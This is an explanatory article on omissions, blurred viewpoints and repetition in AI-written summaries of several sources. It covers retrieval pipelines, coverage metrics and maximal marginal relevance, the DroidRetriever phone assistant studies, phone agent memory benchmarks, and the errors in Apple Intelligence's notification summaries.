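# Omissions, blurred viewpoints and repetition in AI summaries of several sources

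## How a summary of several sources is made and how its errors are counted

A multi-source summary condenses what several documents contain on one subject into a single text. Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write these summaries on request. For example, someone asks whether a pair of headphones is any good, and the assistant searches the web, opens a few pages and writes a paragraph. A source is anything the model works from, such as a web page, post, article, review or phone app screen.

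Every summary leaves things out, most of which the reader doesn't need. An omission here means a point in the sources that the reader needed but the summary lacks. A summary can also blur viewpoints by merging what different authors said into one statement, so that the reader can no longer tell who held which position. It can also give the same information more than once.

Three pages discuss the same pair of headphones. A runner writes that they sound good and that the battery lasts 20 hours. A commuter writes that they sound good and that the battery lasts 9 hours in the cold. The third page is a sponsored post whose author writes that they sound good and are comfortable. A model summarizes the three pages as "Reviewers like the sound and find the battery good. Overall, the sound is praised."

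The sources contain five distinct points: the sound, the 20 hours, the 9 hours in the cold, the comfort and the sponsorship. The summary includes only the sound. It replaces the two battery figures, which a winter commuter would want to compare, with a verdict that neither author wrote. One of its three statements (good sound, good battery, good sound) is a repeat. The word "reviewers" also includes an advertiser.

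### From request to summary

Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure formally in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*. An agent, meaning a model that can take actions as well as write, can search, fetch or stop. A search returns a ranked list of results, each with a title, an address and a short snippet of text. A fetch returns the content of one page. The agent keeps searching and fetching until it stops, by which point it has collected a pool of evidence, D. It then writes a report r = f(q, D), where q is the request and f is the model. The formula doesn't require the model to use all of D. Many systems also cut the pages into passages, or shorten them, and pass only the best-ranked pieces to the model that writes the report. The process therefore has four steps: finding sources, turning them into text, choosing content, and writing.

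Omissions can begin at the search. If the search never finds the commuter's page, no later step can supply the 9 hours. Yu and colleagues list the common causes: dead links, sites that block automated visitors, and agents that read the search snippets but never open the page. A snippet of the commuter's review might well end before the part about the battery. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) reports that one research agent, DR Tulu, used about 93% of its tool calls to search for papers and 0.4% to open web pages.

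A system can lose information when it turns a web page into text, and again when it shortens that text. *DroidRetriever* (Bian, Song and colleagues, 2026) notes that many modern sites load their content by script, so a web agent often captures the page's structure without its main content. *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG pipelines* (Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues, 2026) tested shortening with 2,391 questions whose answers were on known Wikipedia pages. It shortened or rewrote the pages in thirteen ways and checked whether the answer was still there. Snippets of about 100 words, built around the sentence that best matched the words of the question, kept the answer in 52.8% of cases. Using a neural ranker instead of word matching raised that to 74.3%. When a large model read the whole page with the question in view and wrote the snippet itself, about 95% of answers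 survived at the same length or less, so length did not explain the losses. These questions each had one short answer, whereas a summary needs several facts from each page, so the percentages probably overstate how well these methods would work for summaries. *RECON* (2025) reports that its condensing step lost information in 14 of 100 samples, including names, dates and numbers.

The conversion can also cause a blurred viewpoint. If it strips the "sponsored" label from the third page, the writer cannot tell the advertiser's page from the runner's.

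The system next chooses which passages to give the model that writes the summary. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of information lost at this step. (Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, means that a model writes from text a search has found.) Someone asks which of two defendants received the longer sentence. The search finds both sentences, but the passage with the eight-year sentence ranks too low to reach the model, and the system answers that the other defendant, who received four years, has the longer one. The system can also pass on three copies of the same remark, which can lead the model to repeat it.

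All three errors can arise during the writing itself, even when the source material is perfect. Guan (2026) writes in *Attributable by Construction* that a model writing directly from several documents removes duplicates without noting it, smooths over disagreement, and credits one document with what several support. The battery verdict in the headphone summary is a small example.

### Never found, or found and dropped

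The summary omits the comfort of the headphones. Either the search missed the sponsored post (a retrieval failure), or the model had the post and left the comfort out (a writing failure). The reader cannot tell which happened, though the first calls for better searching and the second for better use of the material.

Tu, Kurumthottam and Suel (2026), in *Decompose, Estimate, Select*, separate the two with a measure they call the transfer rate, the share of the required points in the retrieved text that reach the answer. In the headphone case, the model had all three pages, and one of the five available points reached the summary, a transfer rate of 1/5. If the search had missed the sponsored post, the retrieved text would have held only three of the five points, and the same summary would have had a transfer rate of 1/3. The finished text scores 1/5 in both cases, because its score is the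 share retrieved multiplied by the share transferred (1 × 1/5 in the first case and 3/5 × 1/3 in the second).

Tu and colleagues then held the writing model and the number of documents fixed and changed only how they picked the documents. A selector with access to the answer key put substantially more of the required points in front of the model, but the answers contained no more of them. Asking the model to criticise its first answer, name the documents it had underused, and write again did help, raising the share of vital points fully stated by 0.086 over two passes. Asking for eighteen sentences instead of twelve at the outset did not improve the transfer rate. The writer was a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and a stronger one may omit fewer of the points in its documents.

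Stronger models still leave out much of the evidence they find. *APTInvestBench* (2026) tested models on investigations of computer intrusions and counted how often supporting evidence was lost at each stage. For 20.0% of the actions GPT-6 Astra should have documented, the evidence was available but the model never acquired it. For another 22.4%, the model acquired the evidence but left it out of its final citations. The two failures were about equally common, though these figures concern citations rather than sentences.

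Other studies point more to either the reading or the writing as the source of errors. In *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), agents answered clinical questions that a current evidence review covered. Of the 130 answers written without reading the review, 36 failed, compared with 15 of the 639 written after reading it. The agents chose what to read, so harder questions may explain part of that gap. Among answers from agents that had read the review, 18% overstated its wording. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* points more to the writing, with failures of synthesis in 18 of 20 agent logs.

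Leung and colleagues sorted 832 wrong answers from a question-answering system by the step that caused them: 239 came from cutting documents into passages, 262 from the search, 59 from ranking and 272 from writing. After they improved the cutting and passed more passages to the writing step, total errors fell to 534, but writing errors rose slightly to 288. The sorting was automatic and agreed with human annotators on the responsible step only 57.8% of the time, so the counts for each step are not very reliable, though the fall in total errors does not depend on them.

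### The measures as fractions

To measure coverage, a person or a program lists the points a good answer must contain, each small enough to check by itself. Researchers call such a point an atomic claim or a "nugget". The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026), from a long-running series of shared evaluations, describes a program that extracts nuggets from the relevant documents, sorts them into "vital" and "okay", and marks which ones each answer supports. In one variant, human assessors edit the list before answers are checked against it.

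Once the list is made, each measure is a simple fraction. The table applies the measures to the headphone summary and to a longer one: "Reviewers like the sound and the comfort. The battery lasts 20 hours, or 19 in the cold. Delivery is free." The delivery offer comes from a shop banner beside the commuter's review.

| Measure | Fraction | Original summary | Longer rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | required points mentioned, rightly or wrongly ÷ all required points | 1/5 | 4/5 |
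| Accuracy | required points stated correctly ÷ required points mentioned | 1/1 | 3/4 |
| Irrelevance | points the task did not call for ÷ all points mentioned | 0/2 | 1/5 |
| Repetition | statements that repeat an earlier one ÷ all statements | 1/3 | 0/5 |

Bian and colleagues define coverage, accuracy and irrelevance this way when they score their phone assistant, but they call irrelevance "redundancy". Elsewhere "redundancy" means repetition, which studies of long research reports score by comparing parts of a text in pairs. Irrelevance and repetition have little to do with each other. The original headphone summary contains nothing irrelevant, but a third of it is repetition, while the rival includes a stray delivery offer and repeats nothing. *FineSurE* (2024), a scheme for grading summaries, has a measure called conciseness that penalises anything outside the key facts, so a summary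 could praise the sound ten times and still count as perfectly concise.

The original summary is also less accurate than its perfect score suggests. "The battery is good" is not one of the five required points, so the accuracy fraction skips it, and the blurred viewpoint doesn't lower the score. Checking every statement against the sources, as measures of faithfulness do, gives 2/3, because neither author called the battery good. The fractions in the table reflect the presence of an advertiser among the "reviewers" only through the missing fifth point.

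The longer version raised coverage from 1/5 to 4/5, but it was less accurate and included an irrelevant point. Real systems show the same tradeoff. Guan's system has a threshold for how good a claim must be to enter the summary, and lowering it raised coverage but steadily lowered faithfulness. A system can also score well on faithfulness by writing very little. *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights* (Huang, Laban and colleagues, 2023) found a model whose sentences were 98% faithful but whose summaries covered 36% of the varied information in the source news articles.

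Coverage scores depend on the list of points, or nuggets, used for marking. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026) reports official scores for one batch of 25 topics, marked once against nuggets written by people and once against nuggets generated by a program. Median coverage of the vital points was 0.488 on the human list and 0.155 on the automatic one. Coverage figures from studies that use different lists are therefore not comparable.

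Summaries are increasingly marked by an LLM judge, a language model that receives a summary, together with the sources or the list of required points, and returns a score or a verdict. Ross, Tu and their colleagues all relied on one. LLM judges are cheap, but they can be biased. Huang and colleagues showed GPT-4 pairs of summaries, asked which had the better coverage, then swapped the order and asked again. The verdict held in about 60% of cases. GPT-4 favoured whichever summary came second in 17.6% of cases, and whichever came first in 1.6%. When it graded summaries one at a time, it preferred short versions to extended ones. The RMIT paper suggests that TREC's automatic scoring, which does not penalise verbosity, may instead favour longer answers. Newer judges may be more consistent than GPT-4, which is now an old model, but length bias has to be measured for each set-up because its direction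 can't be assumed.

### Why agreement breeds repetition

All three headphone pages agree on the sound. This agreement is a good reason to mention it, because a point that several people make independently is more likely to be true and to matter. It also explains why the sound came up twice, since the writer receives another copy of a point from each source that makes it.

Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, saw this in collections of news stories, where the ten passages most relevant to a query often included near-copies of each other. Their remedy, maximal marginal relevance (MMR), picks passages one at a time and gives each remaining candidate x this score:

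score(x) = λ × relevance of x to the request − (1 − λ) × similarity of x to the most similar passage already chosen

The number λ ranges from 0, where the rule ranks only by difference, to 1, where it ranks only by relevance. Carbonell and Goldstein suggest starting with a low value, around 0.3, to survey a subject, and then using a higher one, around 0.7, to focus on part of it. *Not Worth Another Token* (2026) uses the same formula to fill a research agent's final context.

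For the headphones, suppose the relevance values in the table below. Let two remarks on the sound have similarity 1, the two battery figures 0.6, and all other pairs 0. With λ = 0.5 and room for three passages:

| Candidate | Relevance | First pick | Second pick | Third pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound (runner) | 0.9 | **0.45** | | |
| Sound (commuter, or sponsored post) | 0.9 | 0.45 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
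| 20 hours | 0.8 | 0.40 | **0.40** | |
| 9 hours in the cold | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Comfort | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.30 | **0.30** |
| Sponsorship | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Selecting by relevance alone would have filled all three places with statements about the sound. MMR covers three points instead of one by picking the sound, the runner's 20 hours and the comfort. But the score of the commuter's 9 hours falls from 0.35 to 0.05 because it resembles the runner's 20 hours, so MMR would pick the sponsorship before it for a fourth place. A similarity measure scores a disagreement about battery life much like a repetition. Guan makes the same observation about news, where "30 killed" and "47 killed" lie close together in the numerical representations that such systems compare.

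Guan's own system handles agreement in two moves. It first groups equivalent claims from different documents, using a second model to check that each really implies the other, and it treats the number of documents behind a group as a sign of importance. Only then does it apply an MMR-style penalty between groups. The three remarks on the sound would become one claim with three supporters, worth stating once. (Two supporters would be fairer, given who paid for the third.)

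The evidence for MMR is mixed. Carbonell and Goldstein called their results for summaries of several documents preliminary, and their user study had five undergraduates. Experiments by Tu and colleagues do show the waste that MMR targets. A selector given the answer key covered 86% of the required points with five documents and gained nothing from five more, while a well-trained retriever needed ten documents to reach 76%. But *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) found that MMR consistently lowered the quality of rankings in collections devoted to one domain. Letting a language model choose the passages isn't reliably better. In *Diagnosing LLM Reranker Behavior Under Fixed Evidence Pools* (2026), a GPT model's top three passages overlapped in meaning more than MMR's did, while a Llama model's overlapped about as much as MMR's.

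And MMR governs only what reaches the writer. A model with a single passage about the sound can still praise the sound twice.

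## A phone assistant that reports from several apps

An ordinary web search can't reach much of what people look up on a phone, such as the contents of a shopping cart or a delivery price after a personal discount, because it is inside apps. To compare such things, a user has to open each app, search it, and remember what the last one showed.

Bian and colleagues built DroidRetriever, a phone assistant that opens several apps, takes screenshots and writes one report. The report's key points link back to the screenshots they came from, so the user can check them against the sources.

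Bian and colleagues presented the system at CHI 2026, a conference on human-computer interaction, with three studies. The first tested the report writing, the second compared DroidRetriever with five other ways of doing the same tasks, and the third was a set of interviews. An earlier version of the paper describes smaller studies and gives some averages that the published version shows only in a chart.

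### How a question becomes a report

One test task was to find and summarize reviews of the Marshall Middleton, a portable speaker, on the Chinese social app Rednote. DroidRetriever handles such requests in four steps, each with its own instructions to a language model.

In the first step, the model plans the search. It receives the question and a list of the apps on the phone. It uses the apps that the user named, or picks up to three relevant ones if the user named none, and writes up to three search terms. It also decides whether to stop at the list of search results (enough for comparing flight times), open a single result, or open several in turn, up to a limit that the user sets. Speaker reviews require opening several results because each review is a separate post. This plan restricts what the report can contain. With one search term and a limit of five posts, for example, the report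 can't include a sixth reviewer.

In the second step, a model operates the phone. It works from a written description of the screen. Small vision programs produce this description by finding the buttons, reading the text and interpreting the icons. The model chooses one action at a time, such as a tap or a swipe. The phone highlights the chosen element and waits up to three seconds before acting, so the user can step in. The user can take over the phone, save any screen for the report, or end the search early.

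The third step checks whether the phone has reached the right page. In the published version, the model also flags login, payment and other sensitive screens at this step so that the user can handle them.

Once the phone is on the right page, the system scrolls down four times, about two thirds of a screen each time, and joins the pictures into one long screenshot. The result covers about 3.7 screens of content (1 + 4 × 2/3). Bian and colleagues justify the limit by saying that important content usually appears in the first two screens. This seems reasonable for a product page with the price at the top, but less so for a long comment thread, where a well-argued complaint can easily be further down than the fourth scroll.

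In the fourth step, a model writes the report from written descriptions of all the saved screenshots. Its instructions call for a table if the user wants a comparison and a summary of the main points if the user wants an overview. The instructions also require citations for as many key points as possible, each with the screen number and the original words.

One example in these instructions says that "some users expressed dissatisfaction with this song" and cites only the words "not good" on screen 3. The example demonstrates the format, but it is also a small case of a blurred viewpoint because it turns two words on one screen into the opinion of "some users".

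A model can misquote its source, so the system checks the report's wording against the screenshot. It finds the most similar text element and, if the similarity is at least 0.8, highlights that element for the reader. The threshold allows for small differences, such as a letter that the text-reading program got wrong.

It can also miss wrong numbers. Suppose the report has "Battery lasts 20 hours" and the screen has "Battery lasts 26 hours". The two strings differ in only one of 22 characters, so they score 0.95 on a simple similarity measure, the share of characters that match, and the report still links to the screen. Readers who open the link will see the correct figure highlighted, but those who take the link itself as proof will miss the error.

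### Writing from supplied screenshots

In the first study, Bian and colleagues gave 16 people the screenshots for 13 tasks and asked them to write the reports. DroidRetriever wrote reports from the same screenshots, using only its last step. Because the study left out the search, any omission had to come from reading the screenshots or writing the report.

The tasks included listing the services that could charge an Alipay account without a password, comparing the specifications of two phones, and explaining the nutrients in a baby formula. Two of the researchers listed the required points for each task. The published list has 108 points, from 2 for a question about disabling private messages to 20 for a train timetable. The participants worked at a computer and could copy text from the screenshots. They could use search engines, calculators and translation tools, but not language models.

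The averages below come from the earlier version of the study, which had 10 participants and 130 pairs of reports.

| Measure | People | DroidRetriever |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Accuracy | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Irrelevant points (the paper's "redundancy") | 0.03 | 0.10 |

Multiplying coverage by accuracy gives a rough idea of what happened to the required points. Out of every 100, people stated about 73 correctly and 5 incorrectly, and omitted 22. DroidRetriever stated about 86 correctly and 13 incorrectly, and omitted 1. So the assistant almost eliminated omissions, and it delivered more correct points overall, but it also made more than twice as many errors. (These are products of averages, so the exact split could differ somewhat.)

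People and DroidRetriever also failed on different tasks. People mostly left things out when the material was full of technical terms, as with the baby formula, and their factual errors came from translation and arithmetic. DroidRetriever made its errors in a long list of services and in adding up phone credit. It cut reading time by 90% and writing time by 58%.

Participants rated the reports from 0 to 5 for accuracy, coverage and readability. DroidRetriever's reports averaged 4.62 and the participants' own averaged 3.60. Participants preferred DroidRetriever's report in 83 of the 130 cases, rated the two equally in 32, and preferred their own in 15. They knew which report was theirs, which may have raised or lowered the scores.

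They had also just read all the screenshots, which matters more for omissions. Someone who has spent ten minutes with a refund policy is well placed to notice when a report skips one of its rules. An ordinary DroidRetriever user hasn't read the policy and asked for the report to avoid reading it. The ratings are therefore better evidence that the reports were good than that ordinary users could recognize a bad one.

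The near-perfect coverage was also measured almost entirely on facts such as prices, dates, rules and names. Only one task in the published set involved several authors, the translation of a technical post and three replies, and it accounts for 4 of the 108 required points. The study didn't measure repetition or whether a report kept different authors' opinions apart.

### Finding the screens as well

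DroidRetriever does worse when it has to find the screens itself. In another study from the earlier version, 16 people worked through 16 tasks on a phone, half by hand and half with the assistant. Reports written by hand covered 78% of the required points. DroidRetriever covered 74% when it worked alone and 90% when users could step in.

The assistant reached the final screen in 75% of tasks when working alone. In the first study, when it was given the right screenshots, it covered 99% of the points. The tasks were different, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that most of DroidRetriever's omissions were of information on screens it never reached, and that it left out little from the screens it did reach.

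DroidRetriever scored 0.90 with help from users, who stepped in during 48% of the tasks but only 22% of the steps. Some corrected a wrong action, for example after an unexpected pop-up. Others stepped in because they already had what they wanted, or because they didn't trust the assistant to recover from a mistake that it could have fixed. With this supervision, tasks took longer than doing them by hand, mainly because the navigation was slow.

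The published comparison was larger, with 22 people and 22 tasks, eight of which involved more than one app. The participants rotated through six methods:

- searching by hand
- Qwen, a Chinese language model, with a web search plug-in
- ChatGPT-5.1 with web search
- Claude Computer Use, which operates a computer from images of its screen (here showing a mirrored phone)
- Mobile-Agent-v2, an agent that operates phones
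- DroidRetriever

Participants could step in at any time, so the scores again partly reflect the help each tool received. In the earlier version's smaller comparison, DroidRetriever's reports were more complete and more accurate than those from Claude or a language model with web search. Claude Computer Use ran on Claude Sonnet 3.5, now an old model, so its results are weak evidence about current agents.

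The marking scheme for the published comparison has 104 required points, but it is weak on opinions. Three of the 22 tasks are about what people think: reviews of the speaker, reviews of the video game *Black Myth*, and fans' feelings about more *Mission: Impossible* films. A report on either set of reviews gets full marks for any three reasonable points based on what the tool found. A report on the films needs three opinions from each of two platforms.

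A report could score 100% for coverage by giving six opinions from fans who all want another film. It could leave out everyone who disagreed, or credit the wrong people with a view, without lowering that score. High coverage on these tasks is therefore no evidence that a tool represents a range of opinion fairly.

### Sources a tool cannot open

Some of the tools in this comparison were bound to leave things out, however well they summarized. Nine of the 22 tasks require information from private accounts, such as last month's ride expenses, the newest monitor in a shopping cart, or the latest email in two inboxes. A web search without the user's login can't find this information, which accounts for 41 of the 104 required points. If every task counted equally, a search tool with perfect answers to the other 13 tasks would average only 13/22, or 0.59.

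The true limit may be lower, because a price from a public web page may be wrong for the person asking. Bian and colleagues class the price of a Big Mac on two delivery apps as open information, but they also note that such prices can vary with the user's location and discounts.

A user who sees an obvious gap can look elsewhere. It's worse when a search tool can't get into the app the user named and answers from other sources without saying so. Suppose someone asks for speaker reviews on Rednote and gets a summary of two magazine reviews and a shop page. The answer looks complete, and the user will believe that a retailer's claims came from ordinary owners. The summary leaves out the owners' reviews and blurs whose views it reports, and both problems arise during the search, before the model starts writing. Fixing them requires access to the app, or at least a plain statement of where the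 information came from.

### Details lost between one screen and the next

Other details go missing after an agent has seen them. Bian and colleagues attribute some of these losses to agents storing their memory of earlier screens as a summary. These agents then summarize the information a second time when they write their answers.

Mobile-Agent-v2 works this way. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Mobile-Agent-v2*, describe an agent that reduces its past actions to a short text on the progress of the task. It stores useful details from earlier screens, which they call "focus content", in a separate memory. They write the update as

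FC(t) = DA(Ins, FC(t−1), S(t), P(t))

where FC(t) is the stored content after screen t, DA is the model that makes the decisions, Ins is the user's instruction, S(t) is the current screen, and P(t) is the text and icons that vision programs have found on it. Earlier screens don't appear in the formula. A detail from screen 3 can influence the answer at screen 20 only if the model noted it at the time and kept it in every update since, unless the agent goes back to look again.

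This is a problem for comparisons, because it's often unclear what will matter until the agent has seen the second source. One task in the published comparison is about whether to buy a Vivo phone from Taobao or JD, two Chinese shopping platforms. The eight required points are the price, gifts, payment discounts and membership discounts on each platform.

Suppose an agent opens Taobao first and notes only the phone's price. On JD, it then finds that the phone comes with free earphones, but its notes don't show whether Taobao offers a gift too. DroidRetriever instead saves a screenshot from each shop and decides what is relevant once the writing model has the text from both.

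Poor notes are still much better than none. When Wang and colleagues switched off the memory in their own tests, success fell from 61.4% to 45.5% on the harder instructions and from 88.6% to 77.3% on the easier ones.

Mobile-Agent-v2 did much worse on a later, more demanding test. *MemGUI-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 phone agents on 128 tasks, most of which required carrying information from one app to another. One task involved finding an apartment, looking up a company's address, calculating the commute and writing the result in a notes app. The best possible route through a task took 36 steps on average. Mobile-Agent-v2 completed 3.1% of the tasks and scored zero for retention, which was measured as the share of required details that an agent correctly recalled and used.

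That zero doesn't prove that the agent forgot everything it had read, because an agent that gets lost in the first app and never sees the details it is supposed to remember also scores zero. To isolate the effect of memory, Liu and colleagues changed the memory of M3A, the agent that completed the most tasks on a first attempt, and kept the rest of the agent the same. They tested it on a sample of 40 tasks.

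| M3A's memory | Tasks completed | Required details retained |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 2.5% | 0% |
| As designed | 32.5% | 35.1% |
| With the earlier conversation kept in view | 52.5% | 53.5% |

On the full set of 128 tasks, keeping the earlier conversation raised M3A's success from 32.8% to 51.6%. This is good evidence that an agent loses details when it can't look back. Still, even the best set-up failed to use nearly half of the required details. The scoring was also imperfect, since a language model did the marking and its agreement with human experts on these tasks was 81% by F1, which penalizes both missed and false successes.

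Keeping everything can also cause problems. In the earlier version of their comparison, Bian and colleagues found that Claude Computer Use kept its whole history of taps, screens and messages, and used nearly 190,000 tokens (the small pieces of text a model processes) per task, compared with about 13,500 for DroidRetriever. Claude often failed to retrieve a detail from an earlier page, and material from the navigation introduced wrong information into its reports. When a task involved several apps, it tended to stop after the first.

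A longer history helped M3A and apparently hurt Claude, but the models and tasks were different, so the two results don't contradict each other. Bian and colleagues say DroidRetriever's reports are better because it keeps its navigation history separate from the screens it saves for the writer. This is plausible, but the systems they compared also differ in their models, their instructions and how they read a screen, and the comparison can't separate the effects of these differences.

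### What users said about the reports

In the third study, Bian and colleagues interviewed 13 people about DroidRetriever. The interviewees described reports that missed points, blurred the differences between authors, and repeated content.

Interviews like these can show that users noticed a problem, but not how common it was. Nobody went through the reports to count how often a statement merged two authors' views or appeared twice. The questions also steered people towards certain complaints. Interviewers asked whether the report "deliberately omits certain content" and whether the system had given too much irrelevant or secondary information.

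The answers about what people did next are more informative. Twelve of the 13 searched by hand after an omission. This makes sense, because a manual search can find a post that the assistant never opened, but it takes time that the assistant was supposed to save. People also search only when they notice that something is missing. A shopper who asked for two prices and received one will notice immediately, but someone who reads only the runner's figure for the headphones' battery has no reason to suspect that the commuter got a different one.

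Six of the 13 wanted the report first, with the original screens as a backup, which is the order DroidRetriever already uses. A participant in the first study of the earlier version had explained the appeal: "even when errors occurred, I could quickly locate information in the original screenshot." Omissions are harder to find this way than errors.

### What the original screens can recover

Each link starts from a sentence in the report. If the headphone report gives the battery life as 20 hours, the link leads to the runner's review, where the reader finds the figure highlighted and correct. The commuter's figure of 9 hours may be in another screenshot the system saved, but no link leads there because the report doesn't mention it. To find it, the reader would have to go through the screenshots without knowing what to look for.

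Whether that search could succeed depends on where the system lost the detail.

| Where the detail was lost | Is it in the saved screenshots? |
|---|---|
| In a post or app that the assistant never opened | No |
| Below the fourth scroll | No |
| In a photograph, where the vision programs found no useful text | Yes, for a reader who looks at the picture |
| In the text that the writing model received and left out | Yes, but no link points to it |

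The first row is probably the most important for DroidRetriever, given how much its coverage fell when it had to find its own screens. A list of its searches and the posts it opened would be more useful there, because the user could see that it had read five posts out of hundreds.

In the third row, a picture has a clear advantage over a text copy. *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (2026) describes *DMV-Bench*, which tests this in an agent's memory. The benchmark adds visual details that a written description can't recover to products the agent sees while shopping. To succeed, the agent has to keep the image and remember where it came from. DroidRetriever's writing model works from written descriptions and would miss such a detail. The user could still see it in the screenshot, for example in a photo of a cracked speaker under a review that reads "arrived like this".

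The program that Liu and colleagues use to score phone agents also uses original screens as a backup. It first reads text descriptions of what an agent did, along with the last three screenshots. If that isn't enough to decide whether the agent succeeded, it requests screenshots of specific earlier steps. It can do this because it has a fixed question and a list of steps to choose from, which a person reading a DroidRetriever report usually lacks. The reader may have only a vague sense that something might be missing.

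The original screens should help more with blurred viewpoints, at least when the reader opens them. If the report says that "some users" dislike a song, the link leads to the actual comment, where the reader can see who posted it and that it is two words long. However, the system highlights only the best match for each citation, so when a statement combines several people's comments under one citation, the link leads to only one of them. The others may be elsewhere in the same long screenshot or in a different one.

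All of this is an inference from DroidRetriever's design. None of the studies compared users who received its reports with screenshots to users who received the same reports without them. The good ratings and high coverage are therefore results for the whole system, and they don't show how much the screenshots contributed.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could remove known points from a set of reports, give half the readers access to the screenshots, and count how many missing points each group found and how long it took. The closest experiment, covered later, used contradictory news reports and timed readers as they checked precise citations, but checking a sentence that is present is easier than noticing one that is missing.

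Five posts at 3.7 screens each come to about 18 screens. A user who reads them all to check that the report left nothing out has done most of the work themselves.

### Adding sources as a check on one

Three interview participants thought that adding sources would guard against the bias of any single source. Bias had also been a concern in the earlier version's comparison, where five participants worried that language models with web search might overlook minority viewpoints or include sponsored content that is hard to recognize. One of the five suggested retrieving and analysing a larger set of results.

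The idea is sensible. If the only Rednote post about a speaker comes from someone whom the maker paid, a second post by an ordinary owner gives the report a chance to mention the weak bass. But these are opinions from a handful of people, and none of the three studies varied the number of sources while keeping everything else the same. (Experiments that did so come later.)

The added sources would also have to be independent of the first ones. DroidRetriever opens unvisited results from the app's own list, so five posts about a new speaker could all be part of the same advertising campaign. Searching a second app is more likely to turn up a different view than opening a sixth post in the first app.

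Even an independent source helps only if the report makes its disagreement clear. Suppose four users praise the speaker in their posts and a fifth reports that the battery failed after a month. The report may read "Users are generally satisfied, with some concerns about battery life." The reader can't tell that only one person raised the concern, or that the battery failed after a month rather than having a short running time. DroidRetriever could collect all five posts within its three-app limit and cite each one with a link, but its instructions to the writing model give "some users" as an example of how to report what one screen contained.

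## Apple's summaries of grouped phone notifications

A phone notification is a much smaller source than a screenshot or a web page, and from a news app it is often a single headline. In 2024 Apple began summarizing notifications as part of Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features for iPhones, iPads and Macs. When several notifications from one app collect on the lock screen, the phone summarizes them all in a line or two.

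### How the phone shortens a stack

iDownloadBlog's *How to turn off Apple Intelligence Notification Summary on iOS and Mac* describes what the user sees. If an app has three pending notifications, the summary sits on top of the stack, and tapping it brings up the originals. The feature can also shorten a single long notification.

A small language model on the device writes the summary. It has about 3 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, which Apple compresses to an average of 3.7 bits each so that the model can run on a phone (Apple, 2024). Apple adds an adapter, a small set of extra parameters trained for one task while the rest of the model stays fixed. Emails, messages and notifications need different kinds of summary, so Apple trained adapters for each. It trained them on summaries that its larger server models had written, filtered for quality.

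To test the result, Apple sampled 750 responses for each use, from a mixture of single and stacked documents. Graders scored each response on five dimensions, and a poor score on any of them made the response "poor". Apple reported that its model did better overall than a comparable one. Months before its summaries first got a newspaper headline wrong, it also acknowledged that "summaries occasionally remove important nuance or other details in ways that are undesirable."

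The summaries also have to be very short. AppleInsider's *Discovered Apple Intelligence prompts show Apple's attempt at preventing AI disaster* reports the instructions that users found in a 2024 test version of macOS. Message summaries are limited to ten words, preferably in clauses rather than full sentences. Other summaries have limits of 20 words or three sentences. For stacks, the model is instructed to emphasize names, places and dates, and to focus on the topic that all the notifications share. This suits a group chat, but three news alerts may have no topic in common.

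News outlets published five of the disputed stack summaries in full. They are 11 to 20 words long, which would fit the 20-word limit. One covers three stories in 19 words, the same length as the BBC headline for the first story alone.

### What the false summaries changed

The BBC reported the first two errors below in December 2024. The next two come from the BBC's *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final* (January 2025). Classic FM (2025) carried a Sky News report with four more, and KRDO carried CNN's account of the last error. The table describes the story where no outlet gave the wording of the original alert.

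| App | Original alert or story | Summary | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | The International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu | "Netanyahu arrested" | Lost qualifier |
| BBC News | "CEO shooting suspect Luigi Mangione in angry outburst outside court" (and more) | "Luigi Mangione shoots himself" | Invention |
| BBC News | Luke Littler won his semi-final at the darts world championship | "Luke Littler won PDC World Championship" | Lost qualifier |
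| BBC Sport | Apparently a story about Joao Lucas Reis da Silva, a gay Brazilian tennis player | "Brazilian tennis player, Rafael Nadal, comes out as gay" | Wrong name, origin unknown |
| Sky News | Jess Phillips, a minister: a new inquiry into grooming gangs is possible if victims ask for one | Phillips called for a new inquiry | Lost qualifier |
| Sky News | Gisele Pelicot explained why she went to court, after convictions in the mass rape trial | She "defended her convictions" | Detail moved |
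| Sky News | A court jailed a prison officer whom someone had filmed having sex with a prisoner | "prison officer filmed having sex with inmate" | Omission |
| Telegraph | "Blow to Starmer as supermarket giant backs farmers over inheritance tax raid" | "Starmer backs farmers over inheritance tax raid" | Detail moved |
| Washington Post | Wording unknown | "Pete Hegseth fired; Trump tariffs impact inflation; Pam Bondi and Marco Rubio confirmed" | Unknown |

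Lost qualifiers are the most common error here. Pixel Envy's *BBC Complains to Apple Over Misleading Shooting Headline* gives another example, in which a summary called an anti-vaccine lawyer a "vaccine lawyer". A tight word limit pushes a model to drop small words, but it can't fully explain these errors. Keeping "anti-" would not have added a word, and "Netanyahu arrest warrant" is only one word longer than "Netanyahu arrested", which appeared in a stack summary of just 11 words.

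The model made up the claim that Mangione had shot himself. The headline did not say so, and police had arrested him for the murder of a health insurance executive. Perhaps the model turned the description "shooting suspect" into an event. The other two items in that summary, on Syria and South Korea, were accurate, so there is no sign that the model mixed their details into his.

In the Telegraph example, the summary attributes the supermarket's position to Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, although the headline had called that position a blow to him. This is the closest example in the table to a blurred viewpoint, and it happened within a single headline. So did the Pelicot error, where the summary presented the convictions of the men who raped her as her own.

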